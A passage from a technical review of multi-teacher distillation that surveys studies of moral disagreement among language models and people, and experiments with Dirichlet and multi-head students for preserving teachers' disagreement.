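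Some of the paper's further claims are too strong. It claims as a general result that the combined probability of an answer must be lower than the highest probability any teacher gives it, provided that some other teacher with positive weight gives it less. The proof assumes arithmetic averaging. Under geometric pooling, the combined probability of "it depends" was higher than either teacher's, and it would still be higher if the teachers' probabilities differed slightly. The paper also advises developers to train on the teachers' average instead of summing the teachers' separate losses, because matching the average is "strictly easier" and avoids conflicting pressures. For forward divergence at a shared temperature, the two losses differ only by the disagreement term, which is constant, so training on the average gives a lower reported loss but the same gradients and the same student. The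 paper disclaims any conclusion about "normative alignment", which it says depends on the choice of teachers and training objectives.

*Adaptive Weighting in Knowledge Distillation* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) extends the approach to weights that vary by token, task and context. Its example weights shrink as a teacher's entropy grows, so confident teachers count for more. With five teachers at 0.95 and five at 0.5, weights proportional to $e^{-H}$ would raise the arithmetic mean from 0.73 to 0.80. The axioms also require safer teachers to receive at least as much weight on safety-critical tokens, but they assume a ranking of teachers by safety. On a contested moral question, which teacher is safer may be a large part of the dispute.

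## How much existing models disagree on moral and political questions

No aggregation rule can pass on a disagreement that the teachers don't have. The disagreement a student could preserve therefore depends on how much the available models differ, and on whether their differences resemble those among people.

### Where current models agree and where they split

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models from five developers on 100 moral scenarios, ranging from trolley problems to pandemic triage and predictive policing. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model judged every scenario three times, choosing between two verdicts, and its majority verdict was compared with the others'. All five models agreed on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed. A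 four-to-one split leaves six agreeing pairs and a three-to-two split leaves four, so about 15 of these scenarios must have split four to one and about six three to two.

No model's verdict varied across the three repetitions on more than 7 of the 100 scenarios. The five models therefore look like the split panel of the previous section, whose members are confident but disagree. If we treat each model's majority verdict as certain, teacher disagreement averages 0.79 bits on the disputed scenarios but only 0.17 bits over all 100. Some of this consistency within models comes from the settings, however, because three of the five ran at temperature 0, which suppresses random variation.

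When Madur let the models reason before answering, the average number of agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Teachers might therefore disagree less when they reason, but the increase isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Scenarios selected because the models disagreed the first time will also tend to show less disagreement the second time by chance alone. Half of the 100 scenarios are rewordings or demographic variants of 20 basic cases, so the 79 agreements are not 79 independent pieces of evidence.

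On clearer cases, models can agree more than people do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts and reasons on 500 short moral items from human annotators and from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, and pairs of annotators 88%. The gap was much wider when they chose from a list of ten moral principles to explain why an everyday act was wrong. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the average overlap was 0.69 between two models and 0.42 between two annotators. The researchers picked items for clarity, so high agreement on verdicts is unsurprising. But a student model learns only one argument from three teachers that condemn an act for the same reason, while three people might have given it two or three.

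Average moral priorities are similar across a wider range of developers. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) scored these five by having ten models from nine providers choose between pairs of acts. Sanctity scored lowest in every model and authority highest in eight. On average, authority scored 47 points above sanctity on the Elo scale used in chess, which means it would win about 57% of direct contests between the two. All the models share this preference, but it is weak enough that they could still differ on many particular cases.

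*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values, and found that twelve models differed systematically by family in the values they prioritized. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so the results are weak evidence of how often models disagree on ordinary questions. Developers write specifications of how their models should behave, and models violated these specifications 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most. Some disagreement may therefore come from vague or contradictory instructions rather than from considered moral positions.

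The form of the question also affects models' answers. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), ten models judged 18 dilemmas in more than 1.3 million calls. On a graded scale from −1 to +1, the inconsistency between different forms of the same question ranged from 0.10 to 0.21, but with two-way answers it reached 0.9. The models ranked the dilemmas in broadly the same order, and a model that departed from this order did so consistently, which suggests a real difference in stance. Two-way verdicts like those in Madur's test probably mix such differences with effects of question format. A student model that learnt both would preserve some disagreement unrelated to values.

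### Models compared with the range of human judgement

None of this shows whether models disagree about the same questions as people, or to the same degree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers took dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, for example by refusing to pay for a brother's degree. A language model rewrote each post to remove the forum's style. To reduce the risk that models would recall the original thread, the researchers kept only the 7.2% of rewritten posts that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", an average of 32 per dilemma.

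Each of ten models judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The score is the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of the model's answers that called the act acceptable, averaged over all dilemmas, so lower is better. If 60% of people and 90% of a model's answers call an act acceptable, the score for that dilemma is 0.30. Russo and colleagues also built a "Model Council", which pooled the models' answers. The averages across the ten models in this table are calculated from their individual scores.

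| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model Council | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Best single model (o1) | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Average of the ten models | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Worst single model | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Compared with the best single model, pooling reduced error by 0.01 at temperature 1 and did not reduce it at temperature 0. The models' average error is arguably a fairer baseline, because a developer doesn't always know in advance which model is best. Pooling reduced error by about 0.07 from that average. If every model erred in the same direction on every dilemma, an evenly weighted pool would have exactly the average error, 0.29. It can do better only where some models are too lenient and others too strict, so that their errors cancel. The models therefore disagree in a useful way, but about three quarters of the average error remains after pooling.

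Even 0.22 is a weak result. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five levels of human consensus, from an even split to unanimity. If they are also spread evenly within each level, a model would score about 0.25 either by assigning every dilemma a 50:50 split or by always giving the majority's verdict with certainty.

The models' judgments were close to people's where people agreed, and less close as human consensus fell. On the most contested dilemmas, the council scored about 0.30 and the GPT models about 0.34, where lower means closer to human judgments. Always answering with a 50:50 split would score about 0.05. When people divide evenly, the pooled models typically divide about 80 to 20, most often in favour of "acceptable".

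Temperature made about as much difference as pooling. Raising it from 0 to 1, which restores each model's uncertainty, improved the council's score from 0.29 to 0.22. A developer who collects only the top answer from each of ten teachers loses that improvement.

The models' reasons were also narrower than people's. Russo and colleagues extracted the values mentioned in each explanation and sorted them into 60 groups. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's, and autonomy alone made up 22.3% against 5.5%. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, so models mostly appeal to familiar human values but mention less common ones much less often than people do.

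Changing the prompt closed much of the gap in verdicts. For each answer, the researchers drew a few values from those that people cite on that topic and told the model to judge by them. The average difference fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and on the most contested dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The 0.05 is surprisingly low, because even a model with exactly the right probabilities would miss by about 0.07 through chance if it gave 32 independent answers to an evenly split dilemma. The value profiles also came from the same dataset as the test. Still, the experiment suggests that models can produce a wider range of verdicts than they give by default, so a developer might be able to widen the range of the teachers' answers before distillation.

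The human judgments used for comparison came from Reddit commenters, who are not a representative sample of the public. The commenters also judged the original posts, while the models judged shortened retellings that may have shifted the moral balance of a story. None of the models is newer than early 2025.

### Hesitation within a single model

A model's answers to a hard question can show uncertainty, as a person's can, if the format allows it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a choice between two patients who needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People had already answered the same 14 questions, and each model answered them 60 times at temperature 1. Among people, 17.3% of answers went to the less popular patient. Among eight models, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%.

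In a second set of comparisons, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and general health, while two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Given an older light drinker and a young heavy drinker, the four models would therefore split two to two, even though each chooses consistently. Like the DeepSeek models, people usually put age first, but they made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and was also seriously ill. Averaging the four models would reproduce some of the variation in people's choices, but not the trade-offs that produce it.

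Pooling would not solve the problem in every case, because models sometimes favor the same answer. On questions where more than 90% of people agreed, the models chose the same patient. On questions designed to divide people, most models often preferred the patient whom the human majority rejected. For instance, they gave more weight to expected years of life gained and less to time spent waiting.

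Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across nearly all the scenarios, while models used it in very few. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed little for most models. Having no way to express hesitation therefore doesn't fully explain why the models showed so little of it.

Training on human decisions helped. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people, then tested them on further choices by the same people. When a coin flip was an option, Qwen-3-14B's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. Models that had never chosen the coin flip now did so fairly often, but over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice. They also failed to choose the coin flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had.

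Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not teach models when indecision is appropriate. That may be right, but the test is harsh. Suppose that on every question a quarter of people would flip a coin, and that nothing in the question reveals which people. A model that flipped a coin at exactly that rate would still miss 75% of the human coin flips, and 75% of its own flips would fall where the person had not flipped. Matching individual answers is a different goal from matching the spread of answers in a population. Measuring how far fine-tuning fell short of the second goal would require comparing the distributions of model and human answers on each question.

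Newer models' answers do reflect human disagreement in a different kind of task. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about the philosophy behind each one, such as whether it follows legal rules strictly or weighs practical consequences. The third option was always "Unknown/Hard to Say". Ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered the same questions. All ten chose "Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three annotators differed. For seven of the ten, the most common mismatch was the model choosing "Hard to Say" where an annotator had taken a side.

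This result and the kidney result can both be true, although they look like opposites. The models in the legal study were reading someone else's position, and an annotator who finds an opinion unclear may be reacting to the same vague passage as the model. When all three annotators differ, one of them must have chosen "Hard to Say", so those questions are unclear by construction. Some of the models were also about two years newer, so it is hard to separate the effect of progress from that of the different task. The study shows that a model can recognise an unsettled question, but not whether the same model would spread its answers, or hesitate, if asked for its own verdict.

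### Whether models from different developers are independent

Ten teachers contribute ten opinions only if their leanings are reasonably independent. Statisticians express the loss from dependence as an effective number. If $N$ models have errors of equal size and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their average is as precise as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Answers from different models had errors correlated at 0.591, which makes 30 models worth about 1.65 independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, since the formula never rises above $1/\rho$, or about 1.69.

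Models' errors are also correlated on other factual tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote discarded a correct minority answer on about 14% of questions.

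It is less clear how much a developer gains by choosing teachers from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, whatever their origin. Among the small models in the estimation study, being from the same family made no detectable difference. If the similarity among more accurate models extends to values, a panel of the strongest models from several companies would be less varied than its mix of companies suggests.

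That condition is doubtful, because an answer can be an error only if there is a right answer. On moral questions, the nearest equivalent to an error is a model's departure from the distribution of human judgements, and on the Reddit dilemmas most of this departure remained after pooling.

The best-known claim about similarity between models comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They gathered 26,000 real user requests with no single right answer and had more than 70 models respond to 100 of them, 50 times each. To compare two responses, they converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how closely the two lists aligned. Different models' responses to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests fell between 0.1 and 0.2. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor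 about time, their responses appeared to form two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues warn that an ensemble may not be truly diverse if its members share training and alignment methods.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute Jiang and colleagues' evidence that models give repetitive answers. Their main objection is to using answers to different requests as the baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike, since they share a topic, vocabulary and format. A better baseline is pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. In the original responses, they found that such pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed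 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of repetition. The original study also has no human responses for comparison, and a hundred people might well compare time to a river too, as people have since antiquity.

The objection weakens the claim but doesn't overturn it. Pairs of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found a strong favourite when they labelled the metaphors by content. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses they collected from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of the original responses. The remaining metaphors were many rare alternatives rather than a single second cluster. The researchers conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, and leave open whether one exists.

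For studying value disagreement, measuring similarity with embeddings is a bigger problem than the baseline. "Lying here is wrong because it betrays a friend's trust" and "Lying here is fine because it spares a friend's feelings" share a subject and much of their wording, so an embedding could rate them as similar even though they reach opposite verdicts. The similarity scores therefore don't measure how often models reach the same moral conclusion. The pattern of one favourite response with many rare alternatives is more informative. If moral arguments follow this pattern, a developer who collects a handful of responses per question will mostly get the favourite.

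Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each response and compared the average rating with scores from reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. The scores matched the average noticeably less well for the responses on which people disagreed most. A reward model that filters teachers' answers is therefore least reliable on contested material, where its errors could remove a whole point of view.

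### Post-training as a source of narrowness

Developers pretrain a language model to predict a vast range of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) finds that current instruction tuning reduces pluralism. It makes models worse at adopting a particular person's subjective judgements, narrows their output on questions with many valid answers, and moves their answer distributions further from those of human populations. Pretrained models do better on these measures but are harder to use because they follow instructions poorly.

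The teachers are usually instruction-tuned, so much of the narrowing happens before distillation. Researchers who compared only the student with the public would mistakenly attribute that narrowing to distillation.

Instruction tuning does not necessarily narrow a model's answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), the paper behind part of the dissertation, trains models on data from more than 40 sources in which the right output is a varied set of answers rather than one preferred response. This improved instruction-following and brought the models' answer distributions closer to human ones than those of pretrained models. Together with the kidney experiment, this result suggests that much of the narrowing comes from training on one approved answer per question, and that training on many people's answers reduces it. Distillation from several teachers could therefore narrow a model's answers or preserve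 their variety, depending on whether the developer keeps one answer per question or many.

### Mixed panels and models that deliberate

Developers sometimes have models discuss a question before recording an answer. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) tested whether a panel of different models keeps more disagreement than a panel of copies of one model. Three models each argued for a different policy. Seven others, each assigned an outlook such as caution or efficiency, then read the debate and separately ranked the three policies. These seven were all copies of Mistral-7B in some runs and different small models in others.

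Mixing different models in a panel reduced agreement on both topics. For child welfare, the measure of first-choice concentration fell from 70.9% to 46.1%, meaning the leading policy's support dropped from about 5.6 of the seven votes to 4.5. For housing, it fell from 46.0% to 22.9%, or from about 4.5 votes to 3.4, close to the minimum of three. Public housing won 23 of 25 runs when the panel consisted of copies of Mistral-7B. With the mixed panel, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing 12 and deregulation three, with five ties. On child welfare, the option that offered families far more resources than the others still won 32 of the mixed panel's 35 runs.

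The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of diversity. Sela gave each model the outlook it had expressed best in earlier tests, so the mixed panel may have played its parts better as well as being more varied. The baseline used only one model, and a different one might have agreed with itself less. Because the evaluators were told to take different outlooks, the experiment shows how well panels sustain assigned disagreements and is weaker evidence about the views the models would give unprompted.

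In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 scored how well each evaluator's reasoning fitted its assigned outlook, and Sela weighted the votes by these scores. On child welfare, the weighting reduced concentration from 46.1% to 40.8%, because several evaluators who backed the favourite had reasoned poorly. On housing, it raised concentration from 22.9% to 26.6%, because the best-scoring evaluators favoured the same policy, although the rise was not statistically significant. A developer who weights teachers by the quality of their arguments could likewise unintentionally widen or narrow the range of views in the student's training target.

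In an early version of the system, letting the evaluators see each other's criticisms made matters worse, because they switched to whichever policy nobody had criticised, often one that none of them had originally supported. The evaluators were models with seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may switch less often.

Discussion can also shift moral judgments when all the participants are copies of the same model. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had copies discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or threes for up to six rounds, and compared their ratings with those the model gave alone. In dilemmas that involve directly harming one person to help several others, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. With results pooled across models, discussion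 multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the seven-point scale by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas with indirect harm.

Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes people more sensitive to consequences. The models' shift reflected other patterns, such as less weight on moral rules or more equal concern for strangers. Averaging different views can't explain the result, since every group consisted of copies of the same model. A developer who trained a student model on the conclusions of such discussions would teach it a position that the teachers held less strongly when asked separately.

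## Experiments with ensembles of classifiers and disagreeing annotators

The first controlled tests of whether one student can keep the disagreement among many teachers used image classifiers. Researchers can compare the student's probabilities for an image with each teacher's, which is much harder to do with essays about euthanasia. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2022. It usually aimed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because the members of a good ensemble disagree about them. Related research uses human annotators as the teachers, and their disagreements are often about values.

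### Students that output a distribution over distributions

A student that learns only the teachers' average can't distinguish disagreement among the teachers from each teacher's own uncertainty. In Ensemble Distribution Distillation, which Malinin and colleagues introduced in 2019, the student instead outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of probabilities is. The distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_y$ for each answer $y$. The average probability of an answer is $\alpha_y/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters, and a larger sum means that the teachers cluster more tightly around that average. Parameters of 6 for "permissible" and 4 for the only other answer describe teachers that give "permissible" a probability of 0.6 on average but vary a good deal, while parameters of 60 and 40 describe teachers that nearly all give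 it a probability close to 0.6.

The student learns by making its Dirichlet distribution assign a high density to what each teacher actually output. For one question and $K$ teachers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Big[\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0) - \sum_y \ln\Gamma(\alpha_y) + \sum_y (\alpha_y - 1)\ln p_k(y)\Big]$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The terms with $\Gamma$ keep the total probability at 1, and the last term rewards a match with each teacher's probabilities.

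This loss is hard to minimise at the start of training. Classifiers put nearly all their probability on one label for images they were trained on, while an untrained student's Dirichlet distribution is concentrated near an even split, so the two barely overlap. Malinin and colleagues therefore use temperature annealing. They start with a high temperature, which brings the teachers' outputs closer together, and apply the same temperature to the student's parameters. They then lower it to 1 during training, which restores the teachers' differences. They found this essential for training on images.

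Each ensemble contained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting values. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and the harder TinyImageNet. The table compares a single network, the whole ensemble, a student trained on the ensemble's average and a student with a Dirichlet output. All figures are percentages. The detection score is the chance that a random photograph from LSUN, an unrelated set of scenes, receives a higher total uncertainty than a random familiar image, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

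| | Single network | Ensemble | Average student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Error, CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| Error, TinyImageNet | 41.8 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.6 |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-100 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Calibration error, TinyImageNet | 18.3 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 7.2 |
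| Detection, CIFAR-10 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| Detection, CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 80.6 |
| Detection, TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.6 |

The student trained on the ensemble's average predictions recovered much of the ensemble's accuracy but little of its calibration. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was worse than a single network at detecting unfamiliar photographs. A student that matched the average perfectly would have kept the ensemble's total uncertainty, so these losses come from imperfect training rather than from averaging.

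A likely cause is the choice of training images. Malinin and colleagues note that ensemble members differ less on images they were trained on than on new ones, so distilling on those images gives the student few examples of its teachers disagreeing. When the researchers added CIFAR-10 images to the distillation data for CIFAR-100, without marking which images were unfamiliar, the average student's calibration error fell from 8.2% to 1.9% and its detection score rose from 73.8% to 80.6%. Similar additions did little for the average student on the other two datasets. With added images, the Dirichlet student's detection score rose to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and 83.6% on CIFAR-100, about level with the ensemble. A developer who wants a student to preserve its teachers' disagreement about values would likewise need to include questions on which the teachers differ, because a student distilled only on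 coding and arithmetic prompts might not learn how they divide over euthanasia.

### One head per teacher

A more direct way to preserve the differences between teachers is to give each teacher its own output. *Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) does this with a student that has a shared body and one small "head" per teacher. The loss is the average forward divergence from each teacher to its own head. Unlike the usual multi-teacher loss, it can reach zero even if the teachers disagree, because each head has to match only one teacher.

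In the first phase of training, the student learns the ensemble's average with a single head. In the second, that head is copied once for each remaining teacher, and each head trains on its own teacher's outputs. Without the first phase, training sometimes failed to converge.

With 50 teachers on CIFAR-10, Hydra was the most accurate student but kept less of the teachers' disagreement than the Dirichlet student did. Its accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 89.3% for an average student, 87.3% for a Dirichlet student and 92.3% for the ensemble. Teacher disagreement on the test images was 0.1055 for the ensemble, 0.0280 for the Dirichlet student and 0.0074 for Hydra. Hydra kept about 7% of the ensemble's disagreement, even though it had a separate output for every teacher.

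The heads probably stayed alike because they began as copies, shared all but the last block of layers, and were trained on images on which the teachers mostly agreed. Larger heads helped when Tran and colleagues tested the student on shifted images. Training on questions where the teachers clearly disagree would put much more pressure on the heads to differ, so the 7% may understate how well the design could work for values. The paper includes no such test. Hydra is also much larger than a student with a single head, with 29% as many parameters as the 50-member ensemble compared with 2%.

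### Thousands of answers, and teachers that all agree

Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and the original Dirichlet loss fails at that scale. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales explain why in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021). The loss contains the logarithm of every probability, and logarithms magnify differences between tiny numbers. It makes no practical difference whether a teacher gives "carrot" one chance in a million or one in a billion, but with thousands of such labels, these differences dominate the training signal. The original loss did not begin to converge on the researchers' large tasks.

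Ryabinin and colleagues instead trained the student to match a "proxy target". For each input, they calculated a Dirichlet distribution with the ensemble's mean and roughly its spread, then minimised the reverse divergence from the student's distribution to this target. They added 1 to every parameter to keep the calculation stable. The proxy is deliberately simple, and they state that they did not try to model an ensemble with several peaks. They did not test Hydra, because a head for every teacher requires a lot of computing resources with even 1,000 possible labels.

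On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the new student was 77.1% accurate, about the same as an average student and two points below the ensemble of ten. Its results on disagreement were more mixed. On the hardest set of unfamiliar images, a measure of disagreement gave a detection score of 62.7% for the ensemble and 62.9% for the proxy targets, but only 53.2% for the student. Replacing ten teachers with one Dirichlet distribution had lost almost nothing useful here, so the student's lower score came from its failure to learn the target.

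Their other test, the closest of these experiments to ordinary language modelling, used ten English-to-German translation models with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens as teachers. When the researchers shuffled the words of the input, disagreement detected this with a score of 97.4% in the ensemble and 97.1% in the student, whereas the student's total uncertainty scored only 78.3%. When they used French sentences instead of English ones, the ensemble's total uncertainty scored 25.0%, so the models were usually more certain about French than about English. The ensemble's disagreement still scored 73.6%, and the student's 60.1%. Disagreement can therefore provide information that total uncertainty lacks, and a single student can keep a good part of it even with a large vocabulary.

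However, Fathullah and Gales (2022), in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, point out that the method is useful only when the ensemble's members disagree and are not overconfident. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, in which case they all give the same label with near certainty, and a Dirichlet student learns little more than that label. Fathullah and Gales create variety by adding random noise inside one network and treating its varying outputs as those of different teachers. This may help a classifier notice unfamiliar images, but noise seems unlikely to produce different moral perspectives.

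Teachers may confidently give opposite answers to moral questions. Their disagreement is then large, and the student's output may not be able to represent it.

### Distilling uncertainty into Mistral 7B

Nemani and colleagues used a Dirichlet student with Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They call the method evidential distillation because they treat the sum of the Dirichlet parameters as the amount of evidence behind a prediction. All the teachers came from the same Mistral model. In one version, the researchers gave the model about 10 to 20 prompts with the same meaning and weighted each prompt by how well it worked on labelled examples. In the other, they sampled 10,000 plausible settings of the model's fine-tuned weights. They trained one student with ordinary probabilities, called the softmax student, and one with a Dirichlet output.

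The tasks were to judge whether Amazon reviews and film reviews (the SST2 dataset) were positive, to detect spam among YouTube comments, and to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics. The table gives the expected calibration error, where lower is better.

| | Prompt teacher | Softmax student | Dirichlet student | Sampled-weight teacher | Softmax student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
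| Amazon | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| SST2 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| YouTube | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.097 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Yahoo | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

With the prompt teacher, the Dirichlet student was better calibrated than the softmax student on three of the four tasks and much worse on the fourth, YouTube comments. With the sampled-weight teacher, the softmax student was better calibrated on three of the four, though some of the gaps are within the variation between runs. Both students needed only one pass through the model, while the prompt teacher needed one per prompt. The Dirichlet student ran 11 times faster than the prompt teacher on YouTube comments and 36 times faster on Yahoo questions.

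The students were often better calibrated than their teachers. Nemani and colleagues point out that a perfect copy could not outperform its teacher, and they attribute the improvement to side effects such as early stopping and smoothing from the Dirichlet output. Better calibration is welcome for factual labels, but it also shows that these students did not fully preserve their teachers' uncertainty.

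A further experiment shows that calibration is a poor measure of how well a student captures disagreement among its teachers. Using the sampled-weight teacher, the researchers forced the student's Dirichlet parameters to add up to the same total on every input. They note that the student then can't represent that some inputs divide the teachers more than others. This student still had the best calibration of all their variants on SST2 and YouTube, so a developer selecting by calibration error would have chosen it on those datasets.

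### Whether a Dirichlet distribution can hold two firm camps

Nemani and colleagues calculate each parameter as $1 + \ln(1 + e^z)$, where $z$ is the network's raw score, so every parameter is above 1. This keeps training stable but limits the shapes that the distribution can take. With two answers, the density at a probability $p$ of "permissible" is proportional to

$$p^{\alpha_1 - 1}(1-p)^{\alpha_2 - 1}$$

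If both parameters are above 1, the density is zero at both ends and has one peak in between. If both are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with most of the density near 0 and 1.

The split panel from the earlier calculations, with six teachers at 0.95 and four at 0.05, requires the U shape. When the parameters can take any positive value, minimising the loss gives about 0.49 and 0.39. The student's estimate of disagreement is then 0.47 bits, compared with the panel's true 0.69. If the parameters must stay above 1, the loss is lowest when both are as close to 1 as possible. This makes the curve almost flat, as if every probability from 0 to 1 were equally common among the teachers. The estimated disagreement is then 0.28 bits, the most that a student with this constraint can give for a yes-or-no question. The average also moves from 0.59 to 0.5, so the six-to-four majority is lost.

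The student would give nearly the same flat curve for two firm camps as for ten teachers whose outputs are spaced evenly from 0.05 to 0.95, though the curve would accurately describe only the evenly spaced teachers. A polarised ensemble therefore looks like vague doubt. The undecided panel, whose ten teachers all give 0.59, is still recognisable because its curve is a narrow spike.

Parameters below 1 avoid this problem only when each camp is nearly certain. If five teachers give "permissible" a probability of 0.8 and five give it 0.2, the best parameters are about 1.3 each, even when they are unrestricted, and the curve peaks at 0.5, a probability that no teacher gives. The loss depends only on the teachers' average log-probability for each answer, so it contains no information about how the teachers group into camps.

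The 2019 version of the method allows parameters below 1, but Malinin and colleagues still found that their student overestimated the ensemble's spread on unfamiliar images. They suspected that the ensemble's outputs had several peaks or a crescent shape, and suggested a mixture of Dirichlet distributions. A mixture could place one peak at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and so could separate heads, because each head only has to reproduce one teacher.

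Nemani and colleagues' figures for unfamiliar text suggest that disagreement can turn into general doubt. They trained the students only on Amazon reviews and tested them on the other datasets. On YouTube comments, disagreement made up about a third of the prompt teacher's total uncertainty (0.08 of 0.25) but only a twentieth of the Dirichlet student's (0.03 of 0.60). On Yahoo questions, the share fell from a quarter to about 4%. The paper describes both components of uncertainty as increasing in the student, but in these two cases average disagreement fell while the other component rose steeply. The limit on the parameters can't fully explain this, because a flat distribution would still attribute 28% of the uncertainty to disagreement.

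### Human annotators as teachers

A dataset in which several people label each item resembles the output of several teachers, except that each person gives one label instead of probabilities. Researchers have tried the same aggregation rules on such datasets, training models on the majority label, on the share of annotators who chose each label (a "soft label"), or on each annotator's labels separately.

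On subjective tasks, majority labels can leave out the views of people who disagree for a reason. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that annotators of hate speech and emotion often disagree systematically, in ways that reflect their values. Their model has one shared representation and predicts each annotator's judgement as a separate task, much as Hydra does with its teachers. Their model's uncertainty estimates matched disagreement among the annotators better than traditional estimates did.

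Modelling groups of annotators may work better than modelling individuals. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Clustering annotators who tended to agree with each other gave consistent improvements over modelling each annotator alone. With clustered annotators, a single network that predicted every group's labels worked better than an ensemble of separate models or a majority vote. A developer with ten teachers could similarly group those that tend to agree and train one head per group, which would take less compute than one head per teacher. However, if a teacher usually agrees with its group but differs on one issue, that difference would be lost.

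Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Diversity*, come closest to distilling different language models on contested material. They asked Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, which have seven or eight billion parameters each, to label news articles on controversial topics as for, against or neutral towards a claim, or as not about it. The three models agreed on only 11% of the articles. The researchers then trained two smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, on either the majority label or soft labels. The students' average confidence was about 60% with majority labels and 30% with soft labels.

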